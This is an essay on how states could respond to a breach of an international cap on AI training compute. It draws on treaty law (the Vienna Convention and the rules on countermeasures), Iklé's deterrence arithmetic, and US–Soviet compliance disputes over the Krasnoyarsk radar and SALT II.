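# Responding to a breach of an agreement to limit AI training: suspend it, keep it, or take parallel measures

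## Breach, suspension and countermeasures in treaty law

A party breaches an arms-control agreement when it fails to do what the agreement requires, whether secretly or openly, deliberately or by accident. The other parties can then keep observing the agreement, suspend or leave it, or take limited steps meant to bring the violator back into compliance. Governments have faced this choice over missiles, tanks and nuclear material since the Cold War. They would face it again under any agreement to limit the training of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, although no binding international limit of that kind appears to be in force yet.

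Suppose states A and B have agreed that neither will train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer). Each side's inspectors may enter the other's data centres, and a joint commission meets twice a year to deal with complaints. A's inspectors find that B has trained a model with three times the permitted amount. As the injured party, meaning the party to whom B owed the broken obligation, A has roughly six possible responses, which differ mostly in which parts of the agreement they leave in force.

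| Response | What A does | A's own limit | Inspections | Forum for talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued participation | Complains, presses B to return to compliance, and goes on complying itself | Stands | Stand | Stands |
| Matching response | Exceeds the cap about as far as B did and no further | Rises to B's level | Stand | Stands |
| Partial suspension | Stops performing some obligations for a time | Depends on A's choice | Depend on A's choice | Usually stands |
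| Full suspension | Stops performing all obligations for a time | Lapses for now | Lapse for now | The treaty exists, but A need not attend |
| Withdrawal | Leaves for good, usually after a notice period | Ends | End | Ends, unless the parties build another |
| Parallel measures | Takes steps over the same period as B, each side's steps conditional on the other's | Stands, or returns in stages | Stand, or return in stages | Stands, and does most of the work |

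These names describe conduct, and A needs a legal basis for all of it except continued participation. That basis must come from the treaty's own clauses, the general law of treaties, or the law on how states may respond to wrongs done to them.

### The cap, and how A would know

A training cap is an agreed upper limit on the computation used to train one AI model. It does not restrict data, algorithms or later uses of the model. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists who advise the United Nations, explains why computation is the usual target. Frontier models need huge amounts of it, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of machines are hard to hide and easy to measure. States can withhold chips, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. One company, TSMC, makes about 90%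 of the most advanced AI chips, so a scheme needs the cooperation of relatively few actors. However, computation is only an indirect measure of what the parties fear. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the size of a training run "sometimes a proxy" for risk. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, plan for algorithmic progress that yields far more capability from the same number of operations. Such progress would make a fixed cap less restrictive every year, even if every party complied.

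Checking a cap mostly means accounting for chips. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, the parties first establish where the AI chips are, through declarations and through inspectors who count them and install cameras. They then exclude sites that could not support a large run. Each remaining data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier re-runs some of the declared jobs in a facility that both sides trust. The operator then tries to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (a round figure, for illustration), a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. A site with 5,000 chips would need nineteen months for that, but twenty such sites working together would need only one, so the people who design these schemes worry about training spread over many small sites. Inspectors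 could start counting chips at once, but most of the other tools need years of development. Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computation could not be verified with the means available when they wrote, but could be after about five years of serious effort. So A's finding may well be an inference from missing chip-hours, and B may well have another explanation for them.

### Article 60

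The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets out the general rules on responding to a breach. It codifies many customary norms, according to the International Trade Centre's LegaCarta note on the convention, and such norms can also bind states that never joined. Article 60 covers only a material breach, which means either a repudiation that the convention does not permit or a violation of some provision that is essential to achieving the treaty's object or purpose.

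The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that drafted the article, chose the word "material" over "fundamental" to avoid limiting the right to violations of a treaty's central promise, because an ancillary provision may have persuaded a party to sign. B's run at three times the cap is a material breach on any reading. B's refusal to admit inspectors could also be one, even if B never trained anything large, provided inspections are essential to making the cap work. A run at 2% over the cap is harder to classify. The definition depends on the importance of the provision and does not mention the size of the violation, but the Commission wrote that the breach had to be serious, and commentators still disagree about whether a small violation of an essential provision is enough. The definition does not require intent, so a run that exceeded the cap because B's engineers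 miscounted can qualify.

If a treaty has two parties, a material breach by one entitles the other to invoke it as a ground for terminating the treaty or suspending it in whole or in part. A could therefore suspend the cap and keep the inspections. According to the Commission, the rule rests on the principle that a party failing to fulfil its own obligations under a treaty cannot call on another party to fulfil theirs under the same treaty.

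But the words "invoke as a ground" limit the right. The Commission agreed that no breach, however serious, ends a treaty automatically, and that a state cannot end one just by alleging a violation. It found many past cases in which a government wanted to leave a treaty for other reasons and used the violation as a pretext. The few rulings it could cite also set a strict standard. Peru claimed that Chile's conduct had released it from a promised plebiscite over Tacna and Arica. The arbitrator, US President Coolidge, ruled that only abuses serious enough to frustrate the agreement's purpose could release Peru, and that Peru had not shown such abuses.

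If ten states sign the cap instead of two and B breaches it, the nine others may unanimously agree to suspend or terminate the treaty, either between themselves and B or among all ten states. A party "specially affected" by the breach may act alone, but only to suspend the treaty between itself and B. Under paragraph 2(c), any party except B may invoke the breach to suspend the treaty with respect to itself, if the treaty is of a kind where a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party" as regards further performance.

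Paragraph 2(c) exists because of disarmament treaties. The Commission explained that a state cannot rearm towards the violator alone: if it stops performing, it also breaks its word to every other party, and if it keeps performing, it may be unable to protect itself. A training cap raises the same problem. A cannot train a very large model in relation to B while refraining from training it in relation to the other eight, so a right to suspend only in relation to B is of little use to it. Paragraph 2(c) lets A act without first getting the others' agreement. The Commission's draft went slightly further and allowed a party simply "to suspend". Under the final text, the party must invoke the breach as a ground, as in the bilateral case, and it may suspend the treaty in whole or in part but not terminate it.

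Whether a training cap belongs under 2(c) depends on why the parties signed it. If each wanted to stop the others from gaining a military or strategic lead, B's large model changes what everyone else risks by holding back, and the comparison with disarmament is close. If they feared that a very large model might cause a disaster wherever it was trained, the argument is weaker. B's run has raised the danger for all ten, but a run by A would raise it again, and A's reasons for keeping to the cap look about as good as they did before. Drafters could settle this in advance, because paragraph 4 preserves any provision in the treaty that applies to a breach.

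### Notice, and what suspension leaves behind

Under Article 65, A must also notify the other parties of the measure it proposes and its reasons, then wait at least three months except in cases of special urgency. A may go ahead if nobody objects, but B is likely to object, and the parties must then seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, either may start conciliation before a five-member commission, which has another twelve months to report. Its conclusions are not binding. The process would take two years or more from the objection. In two years, the computation used in the largest training runs would grow about sixteenfold at the doubling time that the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports.

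A would presumably plead urgency. It could also stop complying and give notice only when B protests, because the last paragraph of Article 65 lets a state that gave no notice beforehand give it in answer to another party's demand for performance. A would then be acting before anyone had checked its factual claims.

A suspended treaty still exists. Under Article 72, suspension releases the parties from performance in their mutual relations while it lasts, leaves their other legal relations under the treaty unchanged, and obliges them to refrain from acts "tending to obstruct the resumption" of the treaty. For a training cap, this last duty would matter most for inspections. The method that Scher and Thiergart describe counts the chips once and then depends on monitoring them continuously. If A takes down the cameras and closes the registers, the parties would have to find and count every chip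 again before they could resume the cap. It seems reasonable to read Article 72 as obliging both sides to keep up their records during a suspension. Either side could reply that a right to suspend the whole treaty includes the right to suspend record-keeping.

It is less clear whether training an over-cap model would itself obstruct the agreement's resumption. The model and whatever A's engineers learned from building it would remain after the suspension ended, but the obligation to train no more such models could resume immediately.

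If A complains but keeps complying, it could lose its right to invoke the breach. Under Article 45, a state that knows the facts loses that right if it expressly agrees that the treaty continues in operation, or if its conduct amounts to acquiescence. A's letter promising to keep to the cap should therefore reserve the right to suspend later. A probably would not lose that right merely by waiting. Under a similar rule for reparation claims, the passage of time is not acquiescence if the injured state does what it reasonably can to maintain its claim.

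### Countermeasures

Suspension temporarily lifts an obligation. When a state takes a countermeasure, the obligation stays in force, but the state has a legal excuse for not performing it because the other state committed a wrong first. The rules on countermeasures are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a set of articles that the United Nations General Assembly annexed to a resolution in December 2001. The International Law Commission drafted these articles too, and its commentary distinguishes countermeasures from suspension under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

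In some ways a countermeasure is easier to justify. The breach need not be material, so this is where A would look for an answer to a run at 2% over the cap. Nor does A have to reply under the same treaty. It could hold back chip-making equipment that it owes B under a trade agreement, for instance, although a measure has a better chance of passing as proportionate if it concerns the same obligation or a closely related one. (If no agreement obliges A to supply the equipment, stopping the shipments is merely unfriendly. Lawyers call that retorsion, and it needs no excuse.)

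Countermeasures are subject to other strict conditions. Article 49 allows them only against the wrongdoer, and only to induce it to comply, never to punish it. They must be temporary and, as far as possible, allow performance to resume. Under Article 51 of the United Nations text, they must be commensurate with the injury, taking account of the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake. Article 52, as the United Nations adopted it, requires A to call on B to comply, notify B of its decision and offer negotiations, though A may take urgent measures to preserve its rights before giving notice and offering negotiations. A must suspend its countermeasures once B's wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a tribunal that can bind them both, and must end them once B has met its obligations. Article 50 excludes force, so a strike on B's data centre could not count as a countermeasure.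 It also keeps existing procedures for settling disputes in operation, which probably means that A must keep attending the joint commission.

If B trained a model at three times the cap, a single run of the same size by A looks commensurate under these rules. It is doubtful as a means of inducing B to comply unless A also undertakes to stop when B does. Reversibility is the larger difficulty, because A cannot undo the run even if it returns to the cap. The requirement that countermeasures be reversible applies only "as far as possible", which gives A some room. In the United Nations record of the 2001 drafting debate, one member of the Commission, Kamto, objected to those words because they amounted to a concession that some countermeasures might prevent performance from resuming. A would have a stronger legal case if it withheld something it could provide later, such as data about its own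 chips or visits to its own sites.

With ten parties, matching runs into the problem that led to paragraph 2(c). A countermeasure excuses A only towards B, so an over-cap run by A would still wrong the other eight. The 2001 articles have no equivalent of 2(c) that would excuse the run. They also leave open whether states that are not themselves injured may take countermeasures. Article 54 preserves their right to take "lawful measures" without settling which measures are lawful.

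A also takes countermeasures at its own risk, because a state is responsible for them if its assessment of the facts turns out to be wrong. If B can later account for the missing chip-hours, A will have broken the treaty with no excuse, and B will be the injured party.

### Withdrawal, and steps by consent

A could also leave under a withdrawal clause, which does not depend on a breach. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows a party to leave in conformity with the treaty's provisions, so A would have to meet the clause's terms but would not generally have to prove anything about B's chips. If the treaty has no such clause, Article 56 presumes that no party may leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. Even then, the party leaving has to give twelve months' notice. A remains bound by the cap until its withdrawal takes effect, and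 B remains responsible for its earlier breach after A leaves.

A cannot use the withdrawal clause to drop the cap while keeping its inspectors in B's data centres, because under Article 44 a right to withdraw covers the whole treaty unless the parties have agreed otherwise. It is also not clear that a right to withdraw includes a lesser right to suspend. Article 57 permits suspension under the treaty's own terms or by consent of all the parties, and a state with neither must establish grounds under Article 60 or another provision of the convention. The difference between the two rights matters in the disputes over Russia's suspensions of the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007 and the New START nuclear treaty in 2023.

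The Vienna Convention has no article on parallel measures. If A and B are the only parties, they can simply agree on them, because all the parties to a treaty together may suspend any part of it at any time. They could agree that A will withhold data about its chips until B starts deleting the over-cap model and admitting extra inspectors, and that A will hand the data over in stages as B completes these steps. If the treaty has ten parties, Article 58 lets two of them suspend provisions between themselves only if the treaty does not prohibit it and the other parties' rights do not suffer. Suspending a bilateral exchange of data might meet those conditions, but suspending the cap itself almost never would. If B has agreed to nothing, A can still announce its own half of the steps as an offer, but if it stops performing any obligation in the meantime, that must qualify as a partial suspension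 under Article 60 or as a countermeasure.

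## Deterring violations by planning the response, 1960–1979

A's legal right to suspend the cap will not deter B if B expects A not to use that right, or expects to gain more than it loses even if A does. Fred Iklé, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this argument when most of the arms control debate was about detecting violations. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960) held that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. *After Detection—What?* (Iklé 1961) applied the argument mainly to a proposed ban on nuclear tests, holding that even inspectors who were almost certain to catch a secret test would not deter a government that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

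### Four kinds of consequence

The RAND memorandum covers four possible consequences of a detected violation. World opinion might turn against the violator. The injured country might react politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go beyond restoration.

Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public's memory is short. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, by the defence analyst Brad Roberts (2001), quotes him on this and summarizes the rest of his argument. Political and economic sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, a weakness because the adventurous ones are presumably more likely to cheat. Sanctions would also be hard to keep up, because the violation is an accomplished fact by the time the injured government has proof, and that government may not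 want to put its other policies towards the violator at risk.

Iklé thought that sanctions would probably fail without military measures behind them. Restorative measures give the injured side back what it gave up by signing. It could resume testing under a test ban, or train a large model of its own under a training cap. Punitive measures go further. Iklé supported them because he saw a violation as evidence of the violator's intentions. He argued that a government that learns its partner is hostile should stop relying on negotiated restraint and arm itself against the aggression it now has reason to expect. The violator would then risk ending up weaker in the long run than if it had complied.

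Responding to a violation also burdens the injured country. Iklé wrote that governments must show "their evident determination to make a double sacrifice": higher defence spending and the risk of a faster arms race. He doubted that they would. In the United States and its allies, a government needs public support to keep up penalties, so the public must see the evidence as authoritative and impartial. Some voters will oppose any military response because it might make nuclear war more likely. International organisations could help sustain the will to punish, but a violator could also exploit their weaknesses.

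### The arithmetic of restoration

Iklé described the bet a cheater faces when the only response is to restore the balance as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose B would gain 100 from an undetected violation, and A has a 0.8 chance of detecting it. If A detects the violation and restores the balance, B gains nothing. B's expected gain from cheating is therefore 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20. Better inspection lowers that gain, but only certain detection would reduce it to zero. At a detection chance of 0.95, B still expects to gain 5.

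To deter B, A must add a penalty P that B suffers only if A detects the violation. B's expected gain becomes 20 − 0.8P, which is negative once P exceeds 25. In general, the penalty must exceed G(1 − p)/p, where G is the gain from an undetected violation and p is the chance of detection.

That is enough for Iklé's point. But the threshold moves a good deal under more realistic assumptions:

| Assumption (gain 100, detection chance 0.8) | B's expected gain if A only restores | Penalty needed to deter B |
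|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 20 | More than 25 |
| A responds to only half the violations it detects | 60 | More than 150 |
| B keeps a benefit worth 30 after detection | 44 | More than 55 |
| A wrongly punishes B one time in ten when B complies | 20 | More than about 29 |
| B would lose 30 if the agreement ended | −4 | None |

Doubts about A's resolve have the largest effect. If B thinks there is only an even chance that A will act on what it finds, B expects to face consequences with a probability of 0.4. Even with perfect inspection, A would still need a penalty above 100. If A instead made its response certain and left inspection as it was, a penalty of 25 would be enough.

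Restoration may also leave the violator with some of what it gained. A country that secretly tests a nuclear weapon keeps the data, just as B's engineers would keep what they learned from a forbidden training run.

False accusations weaken deterrence because compliance no longer protects B from punishment. The table understates the problem because it leaves out the harm to both A and B when A punishes an innocent B. Better sensors cannot remove the risk altogether. The verification chapter of SIPRI's *Technology and politics* describes the assessment of suspicious activity as a subjective process, inseparable from its political setting.

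The bottom row of the table qualifies Iklé's phrase. "Even" assumes that B loses nothing when the agreement collapses. If the cap spares B an expensive race, or protects it from an accident in somebody else's data centre, then losing the cap is itself a penalty, and once that loss exceeds 25 restoration is enough. Restoration is therefore weakest against a party that signed reluctantly. (Game theorists later worked out when the loss of future cooperation can serve as the punishment over many rounds.)

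Inspection can also reduce the violator's gain, because a programme that has to be hidden must usually be smaller or slower. The framework in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) includes both this effect and the chance of detection. If hiding halved B's gain to 50, the necessary penalty would fall to 12.5.

### Handling suspicions in private

Before A penalises B for a violation, it has to decide that B is guilty. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission, their first permanent body for the earlier stage, when one side has seen something odd and does not know what it means. The commission dealt with compliance under the two agreements they had just signed from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement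 barred the construction of additional fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles.

Robert Buchheim, then the American commissioner, explained how the commission worked at a closed hearing, later declassified as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Each side had a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. They met in Geneva and were in their sixteenth session by September 1979. Neither side was to publish the proceedings without the other's consent. The mandate covered compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could ask about something without alleging a breach.

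A Pentagon paper of January 1976 described the early cases. The White House aide James Connor passed it on with President Ford's comments in *SALT Compliance* (Connor, 1976). One case concerned the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence system. The ABM Treaty prohibited both sides from testing such radars "in an ABM mode", because a radar that can follow incoming warheads could become part of a missile defence. During Soviet missile tests in 1973, American intelligence picked up a signal resembling the SA-5's, and by early 1975 analysts were reasonably confident that the radar was tracking missiles in flight. The United States raised the matter in Geneva that February. The Soviet Union replied in the spring that it had used the radar only for instrumentation on the test range, which the treaty allowed.

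By then the activity had stopped. American sensors had not detected it since late February, within weeks of the complaint. In April the American commissioner said he assumed both sides now considered such use inconsistent with the treaty, and he declared the matter closed. The Soviet side later agreed that it was settled. The United States never learned whether the Soviet Union had been measuring its own test flights, as it claimed, or collecting data for a missile defence. The commission had ended the activity without establishing guilt, and the Soviet Union kept whatever data it had gathered.

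A second complaint, that the Soviet Union was increasingly concealing its weapons programmes, ended much the same way. The Soviet side denied any such pattern. American analysts then found that some of the practices had stopped, and the United States closed the discussion in April 1975.

The commission made no progress on the SS-19, a Soviet missile about 50% larger in volume than the light missile that preceded it. The United States had wanted the Interim Agreement to define a "heavy" missile. When the Soviet Union refused, the American delegation announced its own definition, and the Soviet delegation made clear that it disagreed. The Pentagon conceded that the SS-19 did not violate the text. Both sides left the dispute to the negotiators of the next treaty. A joint commission for a training cap would have the same problem if the parties signed without agreeing on, for example, whether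 several linked runs count as one.

Sidney Graybeal, Buchheim's predecessor, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that privacy made these exchanges possible, because the two sides could clear up an ambiguity before outsiders concluded there had been a violation. He also wanted questions raised as soon as the facts were established, since delay could tempt the Soviet Union to test American resolve. But privacy caused problems at home, and in the paper that Connor forwarded, the Pentagon admitted that its reluctance to circulate the facts may have fed rumours and false allegations. In 1985 the US secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, called the commission "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept".

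None of this refutes Iklé, because the commission could impose no penalties, and in the two cases it closed, the Soviet Union could stop without giving up much. But the commission reduced the risk of punishing a party for something innocent, and it let the United States object while the possible gains from a violation were still small.

### Iklé's question forty years later

When Roberts revisited the question in 2001, the United States had joined more than 30 arms-control measures, many with their own inspectorates or review conferences. He lists nine changes since 1961, several of which make a response harder to organise. Iklé had mostly considered a test ban between a few nuclear powers, where a country has either exploded a device or not. Later treaties also covered biological and chemical work, much of which has legitimate uses and takes place in private facilities. Restoration in kind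 had also become less attractive. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and was not going to rebuild them just because Russia had kept some. If A joined a training cap because it fears very large models wherever they are trained, it would find training its own in response to a breach similarly unattractive.

With more parties, a violation also threatens some of them much more than others. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and that East Asian states did little about Iraq's weapons. An injured party therefore has to recruit states that do not feel injured, and it needs evidence they find credible. He said American credibility was poor after Washington made several accusations it could not prove to its allies' satisfaction, but added that some governments found it more convenient to dispute evidence than to join in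 punitive measures.

Roberts gave the main role in enforcement to the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, a role that Iklé had hardly anticipated. The major treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons make the Council the last resort, and in 1992 its members declared the spread of such weapons a threat to peace. Roberts hoped that the five would act together because their special status depends on their ability to do so. But he described how the Council agreed unanimously after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq must give up its prohibited weapons, then lost that consensus within a few years. Some members wanted to resume the oil trade, while the United States hinted that sanctions would stay until Saddam Hussein lost power, even if inspectors found Iraq free of banned weapons, a policy that would give Iraq no reason to comply.

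The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how much harm a mistaken accusation can do. The United States and its partners invaded believing that Iraq still had large stocks of forbidden weapons. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) recounts that they then found Iraq had destroyed virtually all of them, most soon after the 1991 war. Iraq had broken its obligations to declare its weapons fully and to admit inspectors, and by hiding the truth it had made the false accusation believable.

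Roberts agreed with Iklé on the central point. He thought the underlying problem had "changed hardly at all", and he found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime. But he was less dismissive of international pressure, because he thought that treaties with many members provide a basis for coalitions that did not exist in 1961, and that governments had learned to use sanctions better. He wanted a programme for bringing violators back into compliance alongside Iklé's programme for deterring them.

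Roberts's reliance on the Security Council is poorly suited to a training cap. He was writing about isolated states such as Iraq and North Korea, against which the major powers might unite. A useful cap would have to bind the United States and China, which can both veto the Council's decisions. An injured party would therefore have to rely on its own measures and those of its friends, roughly as Iklé assumed.

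Koch and colleagues examined four long disputes over violations, from Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty to North Korea's nuclear programme. The threat of a response prevented none of the violations, and only one dispute ended in peaceful compliance. They chose cases in which somebody had cheated, so the study cannot show how often deterrence works. Much like Iklé, they advise governments to identify the most likely violations before signing and decide, as far as they can, how they would respond. They concede that governments may not want to be seen preparing for a partner's cheating, and that the most likely violations are hard to guess. When the United States signed the ABM Treaty, an illegal early-warning radar seemed very unlikely because detection was almost certain. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk anyway, and Koch and colleagues conclude that it expected a response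 it could tolerate.

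## How the United States answered Soviet violations, 1980–1992

American analysts found the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983. The United States complained about it for six years but stayed in the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually tore the radar down. In the same decade, the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating a later agreement, SALT II, and in 1986 it stopped observing that agreement's limits. Ronald Reagan was president for most of both disputes, so they allow an unusually close comparison between keeping an agreement and giving one up.

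### The radar and the siting rule

The ABM Treaty banned a missile defence of the whole country. Such a defence needs very large radars to track incoming warheads, and Koch and colleagues report that the Soviet Union took about five to seven years to build each one. A government could stockpile launchers and interceptors in secret, but it could not hide these radars from satellites. The negotiators therefore treated the radars as an early sign of cheating. Each side could build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward", where they could detect an attack but would be of limited use in guiding a defence of the interior. If one side built a large radar inland, the other would have years to respond before any defence could work.

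The rule did not cover radars for tracking satellites. The United States had asked for the right to approve any such radar, and then only for advance notice, but the Soviet Union refused both.

The Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. Although its receiver building would eventually be about 80 metres high, CIA imagery analysts estimated that construction had been under way for two to two and a half years when they identified the radar. If building such a radar takes five to seven years, the United States had already lost about 29% to 50% of its warning time.

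The Soviet delegation told the Standing Consultative Commission that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and that nobody could judge its compliance until it was operating. The first claim was implausible because the antenna pointed towards the horizon. Accepting the second would have defeated the rule's purpose, since the United States would have had to wait until its warning time was gone. A training cap could have the same weakness if B violates it only by starting a forbidden run, because B could then legally build a secret data centre large enough for one.

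American agencies agreed that the radar was illegal but disagreed about its purpose. The CIA thought it would close the last gap in the Soviet early-warning network, while Defense Department officials suspected that it would direct interceptors to their targets. The New York Times' *C.I.A. SAYS NEW RADAR IN SIBERIA IS 'POTENTIALLY QUITE VULNERABLE'* (1986) quoted Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, as saying that such radars were the foundation of any territorial defence. The administration never formally accused Moscow of building the radar to direct interceptors, but it told Congress in 1985 that the radar and other activities suggested the Soviet Union might be preparing a nationwide defence.

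The usual Soviet explanation, that Krasnoyarsk was cheaper, is less sinister. Michael Krepon gives it in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), drawing on a book by two former Soviet arms-control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. In this account, a legal site near Norilsk, in the far north, would have meant building in harsh weather with no infrastructure, so the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff preferred Krasnoyarsk. Former officials told others much the same, adding that Moscow knew the site broke the treaty but expected Washington to treat the violation as a technicality.

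### Why the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty

The dispute over how to respond peaked in 1988, when a five-year review of the treaty was due. About twenty senators from both parties urged Reagan to use the review to declare the radar a material breach. The Office of the Secretary of Defense also wanted a declaration, partly because it hoped this would make it easier to end the treaty. The State Department opposed one.

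In July, Reagan's national security adviser, Powell, sent him a staff paper with the arguments for and against declaring the radar a material breach of the treaty (*Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*). Most officials thought the radar met the legal definition because the construction done so far had reduced the warning time that the treaty was meant to guarantee. Supporters of a declaration said it was the only honest course. They asked what later administrations would do about less obvious violations if the government could not call such a clear one a material breach.

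Opponents questioned the purpose of declaring a material breach. The United States could already respond by building anything the treaty allowed. It needed the declaration only if it wanted to exceed the treaty's limits, and no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. Declaring a breach without acting on it might look weak to Moscow and make later action harder to justify. Congress might also see the declaration as an attempt to escape the treaty before Reagan left office, and pass a law to keep the country in. Such a law could have restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's research programme on missile defence.

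Reagan threatened to declare a material breach but did not do so. In August the White House demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar "without further delay and without condition" and said it would have to consider whether the radar was a material breach (Reagan Library, 1988). The Soviet delegation offered no unconditional remedy at the review. The United States then issued a closing statement (reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, 1988) that repeated the threat and reserved all American rights under international law, as an injured party that keeps complying should. Reagan also told the Pentagon to study possible responses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Two days before he left office, he wrote in his diary that there was no time to change the finding to a material breach, according to the Office of the Historian's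 *Editorial Note*.

Washington also threatened to withhold new agreements but applied this threat unevenly. In March 1987 Reagan told Congress that compliance with past agreements was a prerequisite for new ones. Nine months later he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, although the radar was still standing. At the 1988 review, the American delegation said the radar made it impossible to conclude the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which was to cut long-range weapons. After the Soviet Union had agreed to dismantle the radar, President George H. W. Bush privately relaxed that condition too, requiring in a 1990 directive only that Moscow accept the American terms for eliminating it and make reasonable progress. He signed START in 1991.

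### SALT II and interim restraint

SALT II, signed in 1979, limited long-range missiles and bombers. President Carter asked the Senate to stop considering it, and it never entered into force. According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev each said in 1980 that his country would comply as long as the other did. President Reagan considered the treaty fatally flawed but made a similar promise in May 1982, and this policy became known as interim restraint. Since the American commitment was only a conditional promise, Reagan did not need to prove a material breach to end it.

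SALT II allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile, and Reagan said the Soviet SS-25 was a second. He also objected to the Soviet Union encrypting the data its missiles transmitted during flight tests, which made verification harder.

The decision first became pressing in June 1985, when a new American missile submarine was about to put to sea. To stay within the limits, Reagan agreed to dismantle an older Poseidon submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*. His statement promised "appropriate and proportionate responses" that would protect American security, encourage Moscow to correct its violations and penalize cheating (Reagan Library 1985). He would give the Soviet Union more time to correct the violations it still could. But it could not undo the flight tests of the SS-25, so he reserved the right to respond to that missile when he chose. He mentioned Midgetman, a small American missile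 then in development. This was the closest the statement came to a matching response, because Midgetman, like the SS-25, would have been a second new type of missile.

Under a training cap, a finished model would be more like the SS-25, and an illegal data centre that has not yet trained anything would be more like the radar.

The Los Angeles Times' *REAGAN* described the new policy as tit-for-tat and noted that Reagan had not yet acted on it. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords* reported that Moscow accused him of "crawling" out of the treaty instead of openly renouncing it. That December the conservative Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* set out a middle course in which the United States would respond to particular violations but voluntarily observe the rest of the treaty.

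On 27 May 1986 Reagan went further and announced that the United States would plan its forces according to the Soviet threat, "not on standards contained in the SALT structure" (Reagan Library 1986). He said Moscow had failed the three tests he had set it, which were to correct its violations, reverse its military build-up and negotiate seriously. The United States would still stay within the limits for some months, because the navy was retiring two more Poseidon submarines that were not worth refuelling. It would exceed them near the end of the year, when it equipped its 131st B-52 bomber to carry cruise missiles. Reagan said he would take it into account if the Soviet Union changed course before then. The bomber entered service in November, and the United States retired nothing to compensate.

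Reagan already wanted most of the other measures he presented as a response. He would continue SDI and the existing modernisation of nuclear forces, ask Congress for more land-based missiles, and speed up work on a new cruise missile without buying more of them than planned. He also promised not to deploy more strategic delivery vehicles or ballistic-missile warheads than the Soviet Union, provided the threat did not change significantly. In Iklé's terms, this response was restoration with little punishment.

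It is hard to see how the bomber was a proportionate response to the Soviet violation. It exceeded a different limit from the one Reagan said the SS-25 had broken, and he set no ceiling on the American response other than the Soviet totals. Hugh De Santis, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued against the decision in a 1986 Los Angeles Times article, *President's Response to 'Cheating' Is Out of Proportion*. He wrote that some officials hoped Moscow would become more intransigent, because that would free the administration from restraint.

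Critics could also use Reagan's own figures to argue that ending SALT II's limits would free the Soviet Union, as well as the United States, to deploy more launchers. The treaty capped launchers with multiple warheads, and the Soviet Union was only a few launchers below two of these ceilings. Reagan replied that the caps did not cover warheads. Soviet missiles had carried about 7,000 warheads when the treaty was signed and by then carried more than 9,000.

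The administration was also divided. The Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to end interim restraint, while the State Department wanted to keep it. Congress had passed legislation that gave its view on any change of policy and asked for a report on how the Soviet Union might react. Speakes (1986) explained in *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes* that the White House had consulted congressional leaders and major allies before the announcement but kept the substance confidential. In July the White House offered to answer Soviet questions at a special session of the Standing Consultative Commission.

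Congress backed the president on the radar itself. According to the senators' letter, the House had voted unanimously, and the Senate overwhelmingly, to support the finding of a violation. European allies agreed that the radar was illegal but were unconvinced that it was part of a plan for nationwide defence. Roberts attributes part of their distrust to the administration's earlier claim, which failed to win support, that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia.

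The SS-25 stayed in service after the United States left SALT II, and negotiations continued. Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, narrowed their differences at Reykjavik in October 1986 and signed the INF Treaty a year after the bomber entered service. Leaving might have achieved more if Moscow had badly wanted Reagan to stay, but the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 anyway.

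### Why Moscow gave up the radar

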